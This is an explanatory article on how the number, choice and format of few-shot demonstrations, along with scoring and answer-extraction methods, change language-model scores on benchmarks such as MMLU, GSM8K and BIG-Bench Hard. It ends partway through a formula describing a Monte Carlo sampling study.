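# How the number and choice of few-shot examples change language-model benchmark scores

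## What is a few-shot benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and usually report the percentage of correct answers. For many benchmarks, the evaluator shows the model a few solved examples before the question, and the model has to answer in the same way. The result is a few-shot score. Published results on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), BIG-Bench Hard and Super-NaturalInstructions (both collections of varied tasks) have often been few-shot scores.

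A solved example in this position is a *demonstration*. The whole text the model receives is the *prompt*. A prompt with k demonstrations is *k-shot*, and a prompt with none is *zero-shot*.

### Building a prompt

Take an invented arithmetic problem about a baker. Its zero-shot prompt has only an instruction and the test question:

```
Solve the problem. Give the answer as a number.

Problem: A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left?
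Answer:
```

The text breaks off after "Answer:" because a language model works by continuing text, and a number (here 15) is now a likely continuation. For a two-shot prompt, the evaluator puts two demonstrations between the instruction and the test question:

```
Solve the problem. Give the answer as a number.

Problem: Mia has 3 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?
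Answer: 19

Problem: A bus carries 20 people. At a stop 7 get off and 4 get on. How many people are on the bus?
Answer: 17

Problem: A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left?
Answer:
```

These are *answer-only demonstrations*. A *chain-of-thought demonstration* gives the reasoning steps before the answer, so the two-shot prompt becomes:

```
Solve the problem. Give the answer as a number.

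Problem: Mia has 3 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?
Answer: 3 boxes of 8 pencils hold 3 × 8 = 24 pencils. After giving away 5, she has 24 − 5 = 19. The answer is 19.

Problem: A bus carries 20 people. At a stop 7 get off and 4 get on. How many people are on the bus?
Answer: After 7 people get off, 20 − 7 = 13 remain. After 4 get on, there are 13 + 4 = 17. The answer is 17.

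Problem: A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left?
Answer:
```

A model that continues this pattern will work out 4 × 6 = 24 and 24 − 9 = 15 before it gives its answer. In *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) write the general form as q₁ a₁ … qₖ aₖ q\*, where each q is a question, each a is its answer, and q\* is the test question. Chain-of-thought demonstrations add a rationale r between each q and its a.

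A *demonstration set* is the particular demonstrations used, in their order. A *standard demonstration set* is a published set that many evaluators reuse for a benchmark. The *template* is the wording and layout that stay the same from question to question, such as the labels "Problem:" and "Answer:" and the blank lines.

Demonstrations take up space. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the length of a prompt is roughly

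tokens ≈ instruction + test question + k × average demonstration length.

In the prompts above, the instruction takes about 10 tokens and the test question, with its labels, about 25. An answer-only demonstration takes about 30 tokens and a chain-of-thought demonstration about 60. With eight demonstrations, the answer-only prompt comes to about 10 + 25 + 8 × 30 = 275 tokens, and the chain-of-thought prompt to about 10 + 25 + 8 × 60 = 515. Demonstrations make up roughly 90% of each prompt, and the model has to process them for every question in the benchmark.

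### Learning without training

The model uses the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt as additional text when it computes the probability of each possible next token. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, in contrast to fine-tuning, which updates the weights, typically on thousands of examples of the task.

The approach became a standard test method with GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on more than two dozen datasets with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit. They credited the basic idea to earlier work on GPT-2 and contributed a systematic comparison of the settings. For each test question, they drew the demonstrations at random from the task's training set. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once,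 which typically left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations. By the formula above, 2,048 tokens would fit about 66 of the answer-only arithmetic demonstrations or 33 of the chain-of-thought ones, with a little space left for the model's answer. Where a dataset had separate development questions, Brown and colleagues tuned k by trying a few values on those questions and using the best one on the test questions.

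"Learning" is a loose term for this process. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use the term only when the model appears to learn something new.

GPT-3 was a *base model*, a model trained only to continue text. Given a question, such a model may not answer it. After a lone arithmetic problem, for example, it may write a second problem, as a worksheet would. Brown and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word should follow, so a base model also gives probability to longer continuations that are good English but score nothing. Demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank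 layout let the model infer that it should supply a single word.

An *instruction-tuned model* has had further training to follow requests, so an evaluator can ask it a question directly, without examples. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, recalls that his team's evaluations in summer 2024 still mixed zero-shot and few-shot prompts. By early 2025, he says, everyone was using zero-shot prompts, and few-shot prompts for instruction-tuned models are now very rare. Few-shot scores today therefore come mostly from base models, including those that developers test during training, and from the many older published results.

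### Two ways of scoring

An *evaluation harness* is software that builds the prompts, runs the model and scores its outputs. It can get an answer from a model in two ways.

The first needs a list of options. Suppose the baker question offers 13, 15, 24 and 33. The harness attaches each option to the prompt in turn and computes how probable the model finds it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation. For a prompt x and an option y made of tokens y₁ to yₘ,

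log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. The model never writes anything.

Long options start at a disadvantage because each extra token adds a negative number to the sum. For example, if one option is a single token with probability 0.20 and another has four tokens with probability 0.60 each, the totals (in natural logarithms) are −1.61 and −2.04, so the short option scores higher. Dividing each total by its number of tokens gives −1.61 and −0.51, so the long option scores higher, even though the model's probabilities are the same. Harnesses differ in whether they divide, and whether they do so by tokens or bytes. Brown and colleagues used a third correction on three datasets, dividing an option's probability by the probability it would have after a bare "Answer:", because this raised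 their results on the development questions. Option length is not a problem if the options are the letters A to D and each letter is one token.

The second way is to have the model generate its answer as text. The harness collects the text until the model stops or reaches a length limit, and applies *answer extraction*, a rule or program that finds the final answer in the output. The harness then compares that answer with the correct one. The closing phrase "The answer is" in the chain-of-thought demonstrations helps with extraction, because a simple rule can find those words and take the number that follows.

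Scoring by probability gives meaningful results even for base models partway through training, as *In Case You Missed It* (2024) points out, and it needs no clean-up of the output. But it rules out any reasoning before the answer, so a chain-of-thought test has to use generated text. Generation is also closer to how people use models, and it is often the only choice for commercial models, whose providers tend not to release the probabilities. For this reason, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) used probabilities for models with downloadable weights and generated text for closed ones. Differences in scores between those two groups therefore partly reflect the scoring method.

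### What happens to a badly formatted answer

The two methods differ most clearly when a model does not answer in the expected form. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives a multiple-choice example in which the model's most probable next token is the word "Zygote" rather than one of the four answer letters, but the correct letter is the most probable of the four. The model gets the point if it is scored by the letters' probabilities, but not if it is scored by the text it generates. A demonstration in the prompt makes this kind of answer less likely because it shows that a letter should come next.

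According to *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a model that ignores the format can score zero on generated text, while scoring by probability should in expectation do no worse than guessing. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested one instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 MMLU questions in four setups. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It wrapped the prompt in the model's chat format and then compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of the reply, where this model did not reliably put a letter. A format mismatch can therefore ruin probability-based scores too, without producing garbled text that would reveal the problem.

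With generated text, an answer that the extraction rule cannot find normally counts as wrong. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a study of small models on mathematics, tries the requested answer marker first and then a series of fallback patterns. It records an "extraction failure" separately from a wrong answer, but both count as incorrect in the accuracy figure. The choice of rule matters a good deal. Verma ran Qwen3-8B once on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, froze the outputs and scored the same text with three rules:

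| Extraction rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last number anywhere in the output | 90.37% |
| Number after a fixed answer marker | 87.87% |
| Loose search for phrases such as "answer is" or a final equals sign | 54.59% |

A rule can fail by being too strict, but the loose rule did worst because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

How often this happens varies widely. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 instruction-tuned models to end their zero-shot answers with "Final answer:". They then compared pattern-based scoring with the verdicts of a large model, which agreed with human labellers 97.5% of the time. On mathematics with free-form answers, pattern-based scoring lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-weight Llama-3 by 30.4 percentage points, of which 29.0 came from outputs the rule could not parse. Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7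 points on questions about a given passage, where the rule could parse almost all outputs but the answers it found were often too wordy to match the reference. By contrast, *ABCD* (2026) reports that for most of its models about 98% of outputs on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice successor to MMLU, followed the requested format. Multiple-choice answers are easier to score by pattern, but some models in the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues still lost more than 20 points on them.

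Zheng and colleagues think a model should lose points for failing to follow the required answer format, since following instructions is an important ability. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues argue that it is a separate ability and should not distort a measurement of knowledge or mathematics. The second view is surely right for base models, because nobody has trained them to follow instructions. Zheng and colleagues partly concede this in their own tests, where they used one demonstration for most tasks to help base models with the format.

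### One model, many scores

These choices are all part of the *setup*, which is everything about a test run other than the model and the test questions. The setup includes the shot count, the demonstration set, the template, the scoring method and the decoding (how the harness picks each output token and when it stops). The stopping point alone can change a score greatly. Verma found that Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K with a limit of 8 tokens per answer and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The 8-token limit was too short for the model to reach an answer.

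It helps to write the score as S(M, f), where M is the model and f the setup. On a benchmark that counts correct answers,

S(M, f) = number of questions that M answers correctly under f ÷ number of questions.

A published score is one value of the function f. The label "MMLU, 5-shot" gives the shot count but leaves the other inputs to f unspecified.

The notation also shows what goes wrong when someone compares two published numbers. If model A has a score under setup f and model B under setup g, the gap between them splits into two parts:

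S(A, f) − S(B, g) = [S(A, f) − S(B, f)] + [S(B, f) − S(B, g)].

The first bracket is the difference between the models under one setup. The second is the change in model B's score when only the setup changes. A reader who has only the two published scores cannot tell how much of their difference comes from each bracket.

Differences in test procedure can account for the whole gap between two reported scores. In 2023, the MMLU score of Meta's base model LLaMA-65B was far lower on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face ran the model through three existing MMLU programs, all of them 5-shot. The benchmark's original code, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, gave 63.6%. A Stanford program that checks the letter the model generates gave 63.7%. The leaderboard's program, which used a slightly different prompt template and compared the probabilities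 of the full answer texts, gave 48.8%, 14.8 points below the original code's figure.

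## Which example sets became standard, and who wrote them?

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* and reserved five questions in every subject as fixed demonstrations, so that different models would be given the same prompts. Scores labeled "MMLU, 5-shot" use these demonstrations. GSM8K, which one company released, had no such set until researchers at another company wrote one.

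### MMLU: five questions per subject

MMLU has about 15,900 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The demonstrations are exam questions of the same kind, with only the correct letter given as the answer.

The whole benchmark has 57 × 5 = 285 demonstrations, but each prompt contains only the five from the test question's own subject. It opens with a fixed sentence that names the subject. With invented questions, it looks like this:

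```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about high school geography.

Which river flows through Cairo?
(A) Danube (B) Nile (C) Amazon (D) Mekong
Answer: B

[four more demonstrations]

Which of these countries has no coastline?
(A) Chile (B) Vietnam (C) Bolivia (D) Ghana
Answer:
```

The most probable of the four letters counts as the model's answer, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Hendrycks and colleagues published the questions and the code on GitHub. They also tested GPT-3 without demonstrations. Their few-shot prompt allowed "up to 5" demonstrations, so five was originally a maximum.

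### GSM8K: eight solutions from a different paper

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released OpenAI's GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems and 1,319 test problems. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), contractors hired through Surge AI wrote the problems and other contractors solved them. A problem went into the dataset only if the two answers matched. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and only the final number counts towards the score. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the training problems, so they did not need a few-shot prompt and did not supply one.

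In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) at Google wrote what became the standard prompt, to test whether models do better when the demonstrations show reasoning. Most of the arithmetic datasets they used had only test questions, so they wrote eight demonstrations by hand and used them for GSM8K and every other arithmetic dataset except AQuA, which is multiple-choice. They wrote only eight because the input could be no longer than 1,024 tokens. They did not try different wordings to raise the score. The full set is in their appendix.

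The problems in the set are easy. In one, three cars are in a car park and two more arrive. The solution adds 3 + 2 = 5 and ends with "The answer is 5." Three of the eight problems need one arithmetic operation and the other five need two, which is the minimum for GSM8K problems, whose solutions take two to eight steps.

Evaluators adopted the original version, but Wei and colleagues also tested alternatives in the paper to check that their result did not depend on one person's style. Two other co-authors wrote their own solutions to the same eight problems, and the original annotator wrote a terser set. Wei and colleagues then drew three more sets of eight at random from GSM8K's training problems, which come with the contractors' solutions.

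### BIG-Bench Hard: three worked solutions per task

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 language tasks. In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 on which the best reported model had not beaten the average human rater. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they also dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 questions, no human baseline, or a metric other than multiple choice or exact match. The 23 tasks range from sarcasm detection and film recommendations to Boolean expressions and unclosed brackets. Some papers, including *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025), count 27 tasks because a few have subtasks, such as logical deduction with three, five or seven objects.

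The tasks differ in size. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports 187 questions for causal judgement and 250 for formal fallacies, so an average over questions is not quite the same as an average over tasks. The tasks also differ in how likely a guess is to be right. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, point out that eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers.

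Suzgun and colleagues wrote a prompt for each task and published them all on GitHub. *Watch Your Steps* (2024), which used these prompts as its baseline, describes them as 3-shot with chain-of-thought demonstrations. According to *Automatic Engineering of Long Prompts* (Hsieh, Si and colleagues, 2023), each prompt opens with a description of the task, and each demonstration then gives a question, human-written reasoning and the final answer. Hsieh and colleagues measured eight of the prompts, which ranged from 435 words (reasoning about coloured objects) to 745 words (spotting translation errors) and averaged about 620. Kazemi and colleagues found that the questions themselves average only about 700 characters, which is somewhat over 100 words.

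*ShopX* (2026), a report on a shopping model, lists the settings for a typical run with the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for testing language models. The software puts a task's three demonstrations before the test question and lets the model generate up to 1,024 tokens. It stops the model early if the model writes "Q:", which means it has finished its answer and started a new question. The software then looks for the final answer in the output and compares it with the correct one, ignoring case and punctuation.

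### Super-NaturalInstructions: a definition and two examples

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, collected 1,616 language tasks from 88 contributors, who were practitioners in the field or students on a university course. Contributors also supplied the demonstrations for the tasks they submitted. Each task has a written definition and, on average, 2.8 *positive examples* (inputs with correct outputs) and 2.4 *negative examples* (inputs with wrong outputs), along with short explanations. When contributors adapted an existing dataset, Wang and colleagues encouraged them to reuse the instructions its creators had given to human annotators, so some of the wording is older than the benchmark. One or two other contributors reviewed each submission.

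The customary prompt consists of the task definition, two positive examples and the test input. It is a 2-shot prompt with an unusually long instruction, since the definitions average 56.6 words. Wang and colleagues made this combination their default because it was the most effective of those they tried on Tk-Instruct, a model they had trained on the benchmark's other tasks with prompts of this kind. It may not be the best prompt for a model trained differently.

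Wang and colleagues set aside 119 English tasks for testing, plus 35 for a track that covers other languages, with at most 100 questions per task. The model answers in free text, and ROUGE-L scores each answer by how much it overlaps with a reference answer, so a partial match earns some credit.

### Shot counts in developers' reports

Lambert calls 5-shot MMLU and 8-shot GSM8K the canonical tests for base models. Developers have kept to the first more closely than to the second. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses five examples on both benchmarks. The results table in Google's *Gemma* (2024) gives the number of examples for MMLU but not for GSM8K, and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports no score on either. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *MobileMoE* (2026), which covers small on-device models, both use eight examples on GSM8K, while *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), on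 another small model, uses four.

| Report | Date | Models | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | January 2022 | PaLM, LaMDA, GPT-3 and others | not tested | 8 |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 5 | 5 |
| *Gemma* | March 2024 | Gemma 2B and 7B | 5 | no count in results table |
| *MobileMoE* | May 2026 | base and instruction-tuned | 5 | 8 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | June 2026 | base | 5 | 8 |
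| *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | July 2026 | instruction-tuned | no score | no score |
| *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* | November 2026 | base | 5 (on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version) | 4 |

Some sources also report GSM8K scores with other numbers of examples. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) includes zero-shot results. Somani (2024), in an unfinished draft on shot counts, lists an 11-shot score from a leading developer's report. Somani's list is second-hand and contains at least one error. It lists GPT-4's MMLU score as zero-shot, but OpenAI's report lists it as 5-shot. If the 11-shot entry is correct, that test must have used demonstrations other than the eight that Wei and colleagues wrote.

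A lower shot count also leaves open which demonstrations were used. The harness settings in *ShopX* take the first n demonstrations from the list. Under that rule, a 4-shot GSM8K prompt built from Wei and colleagues' set would contain three one-step problems and one two-step problem. An evaluator who draws four problems from GSM8K's training set instead will show the model harder ones, but can still report the result as "GSM8K, 4-shot".

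Developers have compared scores despite these differences. In its GSM8K results, OpenAI listed GPT-4 at 92.0% with five demonstrations and Google's Minerva at 58.8% with eight. GPT-3.5 also had five and scored 57.1%, but only GPT-4's result is labeled chain-of-thought. OpenAI disclosed in a note that it had also included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data.

Tests with the same number of examples can still differ. *ShopX* and *MobileMoE* both used BBH with three demonstrations. In *ShopX*, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In *MobileMoE*, the harness compares the length-adjusted probabilities of the options, so the model can't write out any reasoning. *Think Twice* (2026), on the Metis-1.6 models, also lists MMLU scores for base models under both "5-shot" and "cloze". In a cloze test, the harness usually compares the probabilities of the answer texts instead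 of the letters. Every model with both scores did 4.5 to 28.7 points worse on the cloze version.

Readers sometimes have to ask how many examples were used for a benchmark score. In the thread *GSM8K eval* on the page of YandexGPT-5-Lite, a base model from the Russian company Yandex, the user entfane asked whether the GSM8K score was zero-shot or few-shot. The reply was that BBH was 3-shot, two programming benchmarks were zero-shot, and all the others, including GSM8K, were 5-shot.

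### The move to zero-shot tests

By 2022, instruction-tuned models such as FLAN and T0 could answer questions without examples, but few-shot testing of such models continued. Lambert dates the general switch away from it to early 2025. In a June 2024 draft, Somani recommended that developers of large models report zero-shot scores, or 2-shot at most, and use more examples only for small models, which still benefited from them.

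The MMLU prompt for Tülu 3, a model that Lambert's team trained in 2024, uses instructions instead of demonstrations. It tells the model to reason concisely and to end with "Therefore, the answer is (ANSWER_LETTER)". A chain-of-thought demonstration shows by example that reasoning comes first and how to word the last sentence. Later reasoning models work through a problem before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, so they need only the format instruction.

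The benchmarks changed at about the same time. Kazemi and colleagues reported in 2025 that the latest models scored above 90% on BBH and that recent model reports no longer included it. They wrote a harder replacement for each of its 23 tasks. Google's results for Gemma 4 include this new benchmark, along with MMLU-Pro and the problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. The models reasoned before answering, and the results table gives no shot counts. *OpenCompass* (2026), the report on an evaluation platform, compares current models on six general benchmarks, none of which is MMLU, GSM8K or BBH. Few-shot scores for finished models have become rare partly because developers dropped the benchmarks that came with standard demonstration sets.

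### Where few-shot tests persist

Base models are the main exception. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) trained a base model from scratch for use in search and tested it on MMLU with 5-shot prompts, taking the most probable of the four letters as the answer, as Hendrycks and colleagues had done in 2020. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) still included MMLU and GSM8K scores for Google's base models, but the Gemma 4 report gave results only for instruction-tuned models.

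DeepSeek tested its 2026 base models on 24 benchmarks and used between one and 25 examples on 20 of them. It used three for BBH, which Kazemi and colleagues had found missing from recent reports. BBH no longer separates these models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than five times as many weights as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but their base versions scored 87.5% and 86.9% on it. On GSM8K they scored 92.6% and 90.8%.

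The older benchmarks still show large differences among very small base models. In the MNN-Pocket report, 4-shot GSM8K scores range from 0% to 58.4% for models with 270 million to 600 million weights.

Some evaluations still use few-shot examples to test models with further training. The developers of MobileMoE gave their base and instruction-tuned models the same number of demonstrations on each benchmark, and switched off the instruction-tuned models' reasoning mode. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* reports GSM8K results for Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Phi-4 models, both zero-shot and with chain-of-thought demonstrations.

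## How much does the score change with the number of examples?

The first demonstration usually changes a score more than any later one. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a 2022 Stanford study, tested models with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations. All of them improved clearly from zero to one, some from a score of 0%, except on news summarisation, where almost every model scored better with no demonstration. Beyond the first demonstration, no gain held for all models and tasks. Only OPT-175B, a base model from Meta, improved at every step up to 16, again except on summarisation.

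Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test on OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. ARC-Challenge, one of their benchmarks, consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. In the table, code-davinci-002 is a base model and the other four are instruction-tuned. The GSM8K demonstrations include chain-of-thought reasoning, and all scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Demonstrations | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
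|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0 | 78.0 | 72.4 | 75.8 | 81.4 | 93.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1 | 81.7 | 75.7 | 79.5 | 82.9 | 94.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.5 | 94.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 85.3 | 79.8 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| MMLU | 3 | 67.9 | 62.9 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 82.0 |
| MMLU | 5 | 68.3 | 63.5 | 65.4 | 66.6 | 83.7 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 57.3 | 78.0 | 91.6 |
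| GSM8K | 8 | 60.2 | 47.3 | 59.4 | 78.2 | 92.1 |

On ARC-Challenge, the first demonstration added 1.2 to 3.7 points, which was 43% to 63% of each model's total gain from 25 demonstrations. The next four together added at most 3.6 points, and the twenty after that added at most 2.1. GPT-4 gained the fewest points, but it also made the fewest errors without demonstrations. Adding 25 demonstrations eliminated 30% of those errors, compared with 33% for code-davinci-002. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, the first demonstration added 11.6 to 20.3 points.

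The shot counts commonly used on MMLU and GSM8K are so close that the choice between them matters little. Going from three to five demonstrations on MMLU added 0.2 to 1.7 points, and going from five to eight on GSM8K changed the score by −0.2 to +3.9 points. The three extra demonstrations Minerva received in OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4 therefore probably made little difference.

Zheng and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 60.2% with no examples and 76.3% with eight, while GPT-4 scored 83.9% and 92.1%. The zero-shot runs copied another developer's settings, so the wording of the prompt may account for part of the difference.

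### When more examples lower the score

In some more recent tests, extra demonstrations did harm. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of Small Language Models with Blueprints*, gave three small models either one or three chain-of-thought demonstrations. On BBH, three were better than one for every model. Mistral-7B rose from 44.9% to 53.0%, GPT-4o-mini from 83.9% to 85.0% and Phi-3-mini from 67.8% to 68.6%. On GSM8K, three were worse for every model:

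- Mistral-7B fell from 40.0% to 34.7%.
- Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 78.0%.
- GPT-4o-mini fell from 94.0% to 92.3%.

These GSM8K scores are consistent with a test set of 300 questions, in which case the drops would be 16, 8 and 5 questions. None is large for a sample of that size. All three models scored lower, but they saw the same demonstrations, so two unhelpful added demonstrations could have lowered all three scores.

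The evidence from medicine is firmer. For *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned 1,407 published case reports into series of questions. A model gets credit for a case only if it answers the whole series correctly. With one or three demonstrations, six general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed within 0.8 points of their zero-shot scores. Three open models with special medical training scored lower with one demonstration and lower still with three. Between zero and three demonstrations, LingShu-32B fell from 20.1% to 18.0%, MedGemma-27B from 15.6% to 13.5% and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B from 9.2% to 5.7%. Repeat runs of these models with an identical prompt differed by only 0.1 points. Wang, Guo and colleagues suspect that the longer prompts exceeded the lengths mostly used in the medical models' training, but they did not test this.

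### A test on 200 news articles

The largest drops in score at low shot counts come from a small study. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 articles, randomly sampled from the standard AG News dataset, into four categories: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The prompt listed the categories and asked for the category name only, and answers were limited to 20 tokens. Each model did the task with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 examples.

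They scored the results by F1. For one category, let P be the share of articles the model put there that belong there, and R the share of articles belonging there that the model found. Then

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R),

and the reported score is the average over the four categories, with 1 as the maximum.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
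| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Gemini's and GPT-4o-mini's scores rose slightly, but chance could produce gains that small on 200 articles. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that they would need at least 700 articles to detect an improvement of 0.04 reliably. The Llama models' scores changed far more. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose by 0.34 with one demonstration and lost nearly all of that gain at eight. Llama 4 Scout scored highest with no demonstrations, and its score rose and fell as more were added. Llama 3.3 70B also scored highest with none, fell to its lowest score at two and then partly recovered, which Dwivedi and Soni call a U-shaped curve. They propose that one or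 two demonstrations start the model reasoning about the examples, while five or more bring it back to short answers, but they leave testing this to future work.

The scores for Llama 3.3 70B in the table are corrected ones. The first version of the parser, the program that did the answer extraction, failed to read many of this model's answers:

| Demonstrations | Answers the first parser could not read | F1, first parser | F1, corrected parser |
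|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

According to Dwivedi and Soni, the model increasingly answered in whole sentences instead of a bare category name as the prompt grew, and the first parser could not find the name inside them. The corrected parser left at most 2% of answers unread and tripled the score at five demonstrations. With the first parser alone, they would have reported that demonstrations drastically lower this model's score, when most of the apparent drop at three and five demonstrations came from the scoring.

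However, their account of the fault does not match the code in the paper. The first parser already searches for each category name anywhere in the answer, so the corrected one could add only variant spellings of "Science/Technology". If all the answers it recovered at five demonstrations were such variants, the model would have put at least 148 of the 200 articles in that category, which holds only 51, and could not have scored an F1 of 0.785. Their example of an unreadable answer also exceeds the 20-token limit, which would have stopped the model before it named a category. The program they ran was probably stricter than the printed one and may have accepted only exact matches. Such an error is easy to make and the correction is believable, but readers cannot check it from the paper.

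### What remains of the U-shaped curve

With four categories, a prompt with one, two or three examples leaves at least one category without an example. Llama 3.3 70B scores lowest at these shot counts. If the model treated the labels in the prompt as a hint about the likely answers, it would have chosen the missing labels less often, and the dip would come mostly from the missing categories rather than the number of examples. A task with two categories might show no dip at two examples, since two examples can cover both.

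The instruction names all four categories, which counts against this explanation. Missing labels also did not mislead every model, since Gemini and GPT-4o-mini scored higher with two and three demonstrations than with none. Scores by category at each shot count would show whether the explanation holds for Llama 3.3 70B, but Dwivedi and Soni report category scores only as averages over all six shot counts.

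At five and eight demonstrations every category can appear, but Llama 3.3 70B still scored about 0.12 below its zero-shot result, so that part of the fall needs another explanation. The particular demonstrations may be the cause, since the study used only one set at each shot count, always grouped by category. The paper's confidence intervals estimate how much the score would vary with other articles, but not with other demonstrations, because Dwivedi and Soni resampled the 200 articles 10,000 times and kept the demonstrations fixed. They acknowledge that their figures belong to "one particular prompt realization".

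The study gives good evidence that Llama 3.3 70B did worse with these demonstrations than with none, but much weaker evidence that the score has a low point at two demonstrations and that adding more raises it again.

### Separating number from choice

The same difficulty affects any curve that rests on one demonstration set per shot count. Let m(k) be a model's average score over all possible demonstration sets of size k, and let e(D) be the amount by which a particular set D scores above or below that average. A researcher who tests one set D₂ with two demonstrations and one set D₃ with three measures the change

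[m(3) − m(2)] + [e(D₃) − e(D₂)].

The first bracket is the effect of the number of examples, and the second is the effect of their choice and order. If scores for sets of the same size have a standard deviation of 5 points and the researcher draws the two sets independently, the second bracket has a standard deviation of √2 × 5 ≈ 7 points. That is about twice the largest gain from adding a first example in the ARC-Challenge results.

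Using nested sets, where D₃ is D₂ with one demonstration added, reduces the effect of example choice on the comparison between two and three shots. Each set's score deviates from the average for its shot count, and these deviations partly cancel because the sets share two demonstrations. But the change in score still combines the effect of having a third demonstration with the effect of the particular one added. To isolate the effect of the number of demonstrations, the researcher has to average over many sets. If scores vary between sets with a standard deviation of 5 points, using 100 independent sets at each shot count gives each average a standard error of 5 ÷ √100 = 0.5 points.

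Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, used nesting and repeated sampling together. They drew 20 demonstrations at random from a dataset's training examples and shuffled them into 20 different orders. For each order, they tested the model with no demonstration, then with the first, then with the first two, and so on up to all 20. Their average for k demonstrations is

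μₖ = (1/20) × [V(first k in order 1) + … + V(first k in order 20)],

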